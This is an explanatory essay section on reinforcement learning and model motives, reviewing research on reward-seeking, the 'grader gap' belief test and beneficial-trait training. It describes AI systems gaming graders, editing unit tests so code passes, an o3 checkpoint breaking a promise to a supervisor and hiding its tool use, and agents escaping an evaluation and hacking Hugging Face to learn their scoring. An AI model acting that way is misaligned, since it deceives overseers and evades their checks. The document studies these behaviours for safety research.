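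Models usually settled on the most accurate format, but not always. One model began with 62 per cent of its answers in one program format and 28 per cent in another, and it switched almost entirely to the second. The researchers then doubled the amount of the first format in the pretraining data. The new model began with similar proportions and was still more accurate in the second format, but it settled on the first and scored lower. Reinforcement learning can therefore entrench a less accurate habit that pretraining favoured.

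In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied behaviours closer to the habits discussed here. They trained two models of similar size on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both started with low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 per cent and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did.

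The researchers then showed Llama worked examples of these behaviours before reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers helped as much as correct ones, but filler text of the same length did not help. Evidently, the model needed to use the behaviours already before reward could strengthen them.

Reward strengthened only some of these behaviours. When the examples combined four behaviours, checking and backtracking became more common, while setting subgoals and working backwards from the target declined. But each of the two that declined persisted when the examples had paired it only with backtracking, so whether training removes a behaviour may depend on which others the model has available. Gandhi and colleagues do not show that the persistent behaviours were useless, so these behaviours may or may not be leftover habits.

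Both studies suggest that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies behaviours a model already has, at least in small models and fairly short training runs. They don't rule out that it can also create new ones. The XLand agent learned its behaviours starting from random movement, though this took hundreds of billions of training steps. A language model could also combine familiar steps into a routine that isn't in its pretraining text, which is roughly what Yao and colleagues propose.

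Pretraining probably makes habits easier to transfer. A model that has read about checking code, sums and contracts may already represent these as the same kind of activity, so rewarding it for checking one could make it more likely to check the others. The XLand agent had to learn any such connection from its own experience. But pretraining also makes transfer harder to demonstrate, because the model may already know a task well from web text even if researchers held it out of reinforcement learning. To show transfer convincingly, researchers have to count how often the behaviour occurs in the same held-out tasks before and after reinforcement learning, as in the terminal experiment.

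Even those counts can mislead when they rely on what the model writes. Early in its Countdown training, Qwen wrote out its checks, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one solution after another until it found the right answer. A count of written checks would have fallen, although the model was still testing its solutions.

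## Motives and social traits that transfer in language models

A coding model that fixes a bug and leaves the tests alone may be trying to do what its user wants, or it may expect its grader to catch any cheating. The output is the same in both cases, so counting good outputs cannot distinguish them. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates two behaviors that people often confuse. A model is *reward-hacking* if it earns high reward through actions its designers did not intend, whatever its reasoning. It is *reward-seeking* if it chooses actions by reasoning about its score, even when those actions are the intended ones.

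| | Reasons about its score | Does not think about its score |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as intended | Leaves the tests alone because a grader would probably notice | Solves the task in the ordinary way |
| Acts in an unintended way that scores well | Rigs the tests after concluding that this will score higher | Circles in a boat race to collect points instead of finishing |

An older game-playing program with no concept of a grader controlled the boat. Meinke argues that a competent reward-seeker is a different problem, because it behaves well under oversight and misbehaves once it predicts that graders are absent, hackable or imperfect. To test for this, researchers need to change what a model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same.

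### Teaching two copies opposite facts

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to do that. They measure reward-seeking by how far a model's behaviour shifts when its beliefs about the grader change. One version of the test concerns a harmless choice in the Python programming language, where a programmer can build a list with a compact "comprehension" or a longer "for-loop":

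1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer for-loops. They also describe a world with these preferences swapped.
2. A language model expands each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals.
3. One copy of the model under test trains to predict the documents from the first world, and another copy trains on those from the second. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show a model acting on it, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.
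4. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The *grader gap* is the difference between the two rates:

gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

Here f is the feature, such as comprehensions, and R is the share of answers that have it. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 per cent of its answers and the second in 40 per cent, the gap is 30 points in the direction the grader favours. Before averaging across tasks, the researchers convert each rate to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), because a rate that starts near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move.

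Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may not believe the statement or may recognise that it is being tested. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code in the user's style. It could have done so out of loyalty to the user or because it guessed that the testers wanted to see this.

The second party, with its opposite preference, is needed because of a problem in early trials. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model with a motive to please users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes users like that style too. Telling the model that users want the opposite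 rules out this explanation for adopting the grader's style.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, after training each copy to please a different party. On short Python tasks, the test picked out the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers blame weak training of that copy, since the original model already favoured the grader. That explanation is plausible, but the result still makes the size of a single gap harder to trust than a change in the gap between two versions of a model.

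### A promise that depends on the grader

The most striking result concerns honesty in intermediate checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In a task called Broken Promises Coding, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the job. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse.

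| | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a habit of finishing tasks | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
| Expected from a firm commitment to honesty | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Expected from obedience to the developer | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| Expected from reward-seeking | Breaks it | Keeps it |
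| Early checkpoint: promises broken | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint: promises broken | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint behaved much as a reward-seeker should, but a single score would have shown this far less clearly. Before it read any documents, it broke its promise about as often as the 87 per cent in the table, which a habit of finishing tasks would explain equally well. The copy that believed its grader favoured honesty kept its promise 91 per cent of the time. Someone who tested only that copy might have called it honest, although it was acting against what it had learned about its developers' wishes.

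As in the devaluation test for rats, the researchers made their change outside the task. They altered the model's beliefs about reward without rewarding it for keeping or breaking promises. Its behaviour changed anyway, which is good evidence that the promise-breaking was not a fixed habit. The model may still think about its grader out of habit, and then use that to work out what to do.

In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the unit tests and that the tests would fail if it stopped. It made the promise, used the tool and did not tell the user. The model seems to have worked out this plan for the occasion. The transcript doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect something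 else, such as its present goals, and the test was not designed to distinguish the two.

The early checkpoint's gap was only 16 points, and both of its copies broke the promise much less often than before they read the documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty makes it more salient to the model, regardless of which party is said to want it. The documents also described situations much like the test, in which some constraint blocks a task. But a general reminder of honesty cannot explain the late checkpoint's 78-point gap, because both copies read about both kinds of preference and only the party attached to each preference differed.

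In a second honesty test, the model had to either falsify regulatory reports or face bad consequences. Beliefs about the grader again affected the early checkpoint's behavior a little and the late one's a lot.

### Does more training make models follow the grader?

To trace the change over training, the researchers tested four checkpoints from the same run on three harmless coding choices. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law against one another in every pairing, which took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader rose during training against all three rivals. In pairings without the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. This suggests the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

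The rise was clear on short Python tasks and Broken Promises Coding, and uneven on two other sets, one of them made up of more realistic programming exercises. Later checkpoints may simply be better at remembering the documents, which could explain the rise. The flat results for the other pairings do not fully rule this out, because better memory would not change those results if the model had no tendency to act on the preferences of users or the leadership. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and found that none accounted for the rise. Still, the evidence for a trend comes from one training run of one model family.

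More direct tests of what the models wrote and did show much less of a trend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives an example in which a late checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones. Across tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the early and late checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Since the two checkpoints' results are so similar, either the belief test detects something that the direct tests miss, or the change in training was narrower than the promise result suggests.

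Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, such as coding, and not of the model everywhere. A contributor to the discussion of *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* similarly suggested that o3 wants to "solve the task" only in certain coding contexts. Almost all the tests here involved code, so they do not refute that view.

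The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. These models earned reward whenever their code passed the unit tests, and they learned to edit the test files.

| Model | Average grader gap before training to cheat | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for the choice between comprehensions and for-loops on short Python tasks. A narrow habit of editing test files would not explain a change in how a model builds lists, and the documents never mentioned the trick, so the rise suggests that the models had learned something more general about pleasing graders. The rise was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less thoroughly. The documents were about OpenAI's leadership and grader, so they may have less effect on a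 model from another company.

### Why Olmo 3 might differ

Outsiders cannot repeat the o3 experiment because OpenAI has not released the checkpoints. Olmo 3, an open model, has public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. In December 2026, vigji used them to try to replicate the experiment during ARENA, an alignment research course, and did not find the effect.

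Olmo 3 may not seek reward. The unmodified Kimi K2.5 had a gap of only 2 points, so evidently not all models have a strong pull towards the grader. Meinke's claim that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking is too strong if it covers models like these.

The teaching may also have failed. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before the test worked reliably. They found that a model could recall the new facts when asked directly but still not use them in a task, so they warn that a null result on a new model is ambiguous. One way to check would be to train a copy of Olmo 3 to please its grader, as they did with gpt-oss-120b, and see whether the test detects it. If it doesn't, a null result on the ordinary model would be weak evidence that the model isn't trying to please its grader.

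The training was also different. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* tracked how often Olmo mentions that it may be under test. These mentions were rare in pretraining (about 1 per cent) and rose when the model learned to imitate example answers. They fell sharply when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, then rose again during reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled them between two versions of the 32-billion-weight model. Noticing a test doesn't mean a model is trying to please the grader, but a model is unlikely to try to please a grader it never considers. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or an intermediate stage may have suppressed the thoughts that reward would otherwise have strengthened.

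### Does learned cheating stay where it was learned?

A model that learns one reward hack might learn only that trick, or it might become more likely to cheat in general. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole, from inserting a required phrase in a comment to altering the data behind the expected answers. The researchers trained models on some loopholes and tested them on others.

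GPT-OSS models cheated more on the new loopholes whether or not the instructions asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked. This resembles Yao and colleagues' distinction between skills and behaviours. Both families had become better at finding loopholes, but GPT-OSS had also become more inclined to use them. Similar training can therefore transfer just the skill in one model and both the skill and the tendency in another. A test that always asks the model to cheat would not reveal this difference.

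Anthropic's researchers reported a wider effect in 2025. Models that learned to exploit their training tasks also behaved badly on tests unrelated to coding. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced some of this outside the company, and a seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo was among the most misaligned models. Models from this family can evidently acquire broad bad tendencies when training rewards cheating. If ordinary training gave Olmo 3 no pull towards its grader, as the failed replication suggests, the reason may be that its tasks offered too little to gain from thinking about the grader.

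The reproduction also found more misaligned behaviour where the model reasoned about the hack than where it did not. One interpretation is that a model whose reasoning states that it is cheating learns something about how to act in other situations, while a model that cheats without such reasoning learns only the hack. But models that reason about their hacks may differ in other ways.

Whether the cheating stays in settings like those of training matters a great deal for safety. If it does, developers could in principle find it by testing models on their training tasks, but if it spreads, tests would have to cover situations nobody trained on. One countermeasure, *inoculation prompting*, reduces the mismatch between what developers ask for and what training rewards, for instance by telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence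 that this helps but can still leave undesirable behaviour in new settings. A model might learn that cheating is fine whenever a prompt resembles the permissive one, and then behave well in tests without such a prompt.

Models' internal activity provides some further evidence. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors of this activity detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished tasks that were easier to exploit from those that were harder to exploit, and that this distinction grew over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

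That last experiment is roughly like deleting a model's written mentions of its grader and seeing whether it still succeeds. The fall in reward suggests that thinking about the grader helped the model earn reward, rather than just accompanying good work. But interfering with a network can also impair it in general, so the result would be stronger if suppressing an unrelated representation of similar size left the reward unchanged.

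### Selfishness learned from one game

Training can also shift how a model treats other people. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) trained a language model to earn as many points as possible in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual textbook scores, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. Over ten rounds against an opponent who always cooperates, defecting earns 50 points and cooperating earns 30. Unsurprisingly, the model learned to defect.

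The researchers then gave the trained model three tests outside the game. In the Dictator Game, a player divides a sum with someone who has no say in the split. Social Value Orientation measures how people weigh their own gains against another person's. The third test was a questionnaire about narcissistic admiration and rivalry. After training, the model gave consistently more selfish and individualistic responses than before.

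A model that acts selfishly in the Dictator Game may have learned the aim "maximise my own payoff" and applied it sensibly, since a player who wants as many points as possible should keep everything. In the fetching example, this corresponds to a house where opening the door is useful. The questionnaire is better evidence of a misplaced habit, because a model gains nothing by claiming to enjoy other people's failures. But it measures how a model describes itself, which may not match how it acts.

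A better test for a habit would put the trained model in a game where defecting lowers its score. Against an opponent that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, ten rounds of defection earn 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, compared with 30 for steady cooperation. A model that plans for its own payoff should start cooperating once the opponent retaliates, while one that defects out of habit should keep defecting and earn less. Training a second copy against this opponent from the start would also help. If that copy became more generous in the Dictator Game, the spread of selfishness would look more like part of a general tendency to apply narrow lessons about other players more broadly.

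### Training for good traits

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make good traits spread in the same way. They wrote realistic conversations that put pressure on traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI新论文* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes a user who wants to write about curcumin as a treatment for Crohn's disease but can't find the clinical study that the model cited earlier. A good answer admits that the model cannot verify the study and withdraws the claim.

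These conversations made up only 5 per cent of the training data, according to 凤凰网科技, and the rest was standard reinforcement learning. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing but trained only on standard data. The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations outside its training set, on topics such as deception, reward-hacking and mental health. If each evaluation were an independent coin toss, a result that good would come up less than once in a million tries. The evaluations are far from independent, because many measure related things, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

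Jagadeesh and colleagues then restricted the topics of the training conversations. The model still improved on health evaluations when they left out health and science, and training only on health conversations improved its results on reward hacking, deception and other matters with no obvious connection to medicine. These tasks have less in common than debugging and numerical work in a terminal, which use the same commands. Pretraining may explain the transfer, as it may for checking, if the model already represents honesty in different jobs as one thing.

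The model was also more resistant to attempts to make it behave badly. Prompts to play a harmful character worsened its behaviour less than the comparison model's, while prompts asking for helpful behaviour worked equally well on both. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice also did less damage to the model, especially on evaluations unrelated to health. However, the comparison model in that experiment had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary training could account for some of the resistance, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

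Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated OpenAI's core experiment with open models. They wrote their own training conversations because OpenAI had not released details of its data. On GPT-OSS-20B they reproduced the main effects: better traits in domains left out of training, better scores on alignment benchmarks, and more resistance to harmful characters. Their runs were short, with 100 updates of 512 attempts each. Results on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic conversations may not have been good enough to teach these models anything, and that newer models have less room to improve.

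Good traits could still spread under either explanation, but the weaker results limit how general the finding is. Both successes came from models linked to OpenAI, so OpenAI's earlier training may make its models unusually responsive to this kind of data. The EleutherAI result is compatible with this, since GPT-OSS models took up a tendency to cheat that Qwen models did not.

The larger difficulty is that a reward-seeking model would also do well on these evaluations. Suppose training taught the model that graders like admissions of uncertainty and dislike flattery. It would then show good traits wherever it suspected an evaluation, in medicine or elsewhere, and might resist adopting a harmful character because it expected graders to disapprove. Højmark and colleagues raise this problem for alignment evaluations in general, and cite an earlier study in which training against scheming carried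 over less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Their method would be a good way to check. Researchers could teach one copy of the trained model that graders now reward confident answers while users want honest ones, and another copy the reverse. If the model had become honest for reasons unrelated to grading, both copies should keep admitting uncertainty.

Testing models in situations where a normally good trait leads to a mistake would help show whether they follow a habit or understand the trait's purpose. If a model accepts correction out of habit, it would probably give way even when the user is wrong, whereas a model that understands what correction is for would probably hold its position politely if it had good evidence. Most evaluations reward openness to correction where it is appropriate, so they can't distinguish between these two explanations.

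### What one incident can reveal

The independent evaluator METR concluded in August 2026 that agents which had broken out of an evaluation seemed to have done so mainly to learn how it was scored. During the incident, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Meinke considers this a concrete case of reward-seeking, arguing that training surely never rewarded hacking into Hugging Face, so the models must have done it in pursuit of high reward.

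That argument works well against the simplest habit, repeating an action that was once rewarded, but less well against a habit of looking for the scoring rule. Reading configuration files, probing what a system allows and searching for tests may all have led to reward many times in training. An agent that does these things whenever it seems to be under test could reach a situation that no training task contained through a series of familiar steps, much as the XLand agent reached a higher floor by throwing objects. It could also reason sensibly about how to get past each obstacle without evaluating whether knowing the scoring rule was worth the effort.

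In an incident, the agents act under only one set of beliefs, so investigators lack the comparison that made the promise experiment informative. They can read the reasons the agents wrote, but those reasons may not have caused the actions. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to replay the situation many times in a sealed copy and convince some of the agents that their score was already final. Agents that wanted the information in order to score higher should then lose interest in it. If they kept searching, habit would become the more likely explanation, unless they had come to value knowing the scoring rule for its own sake.
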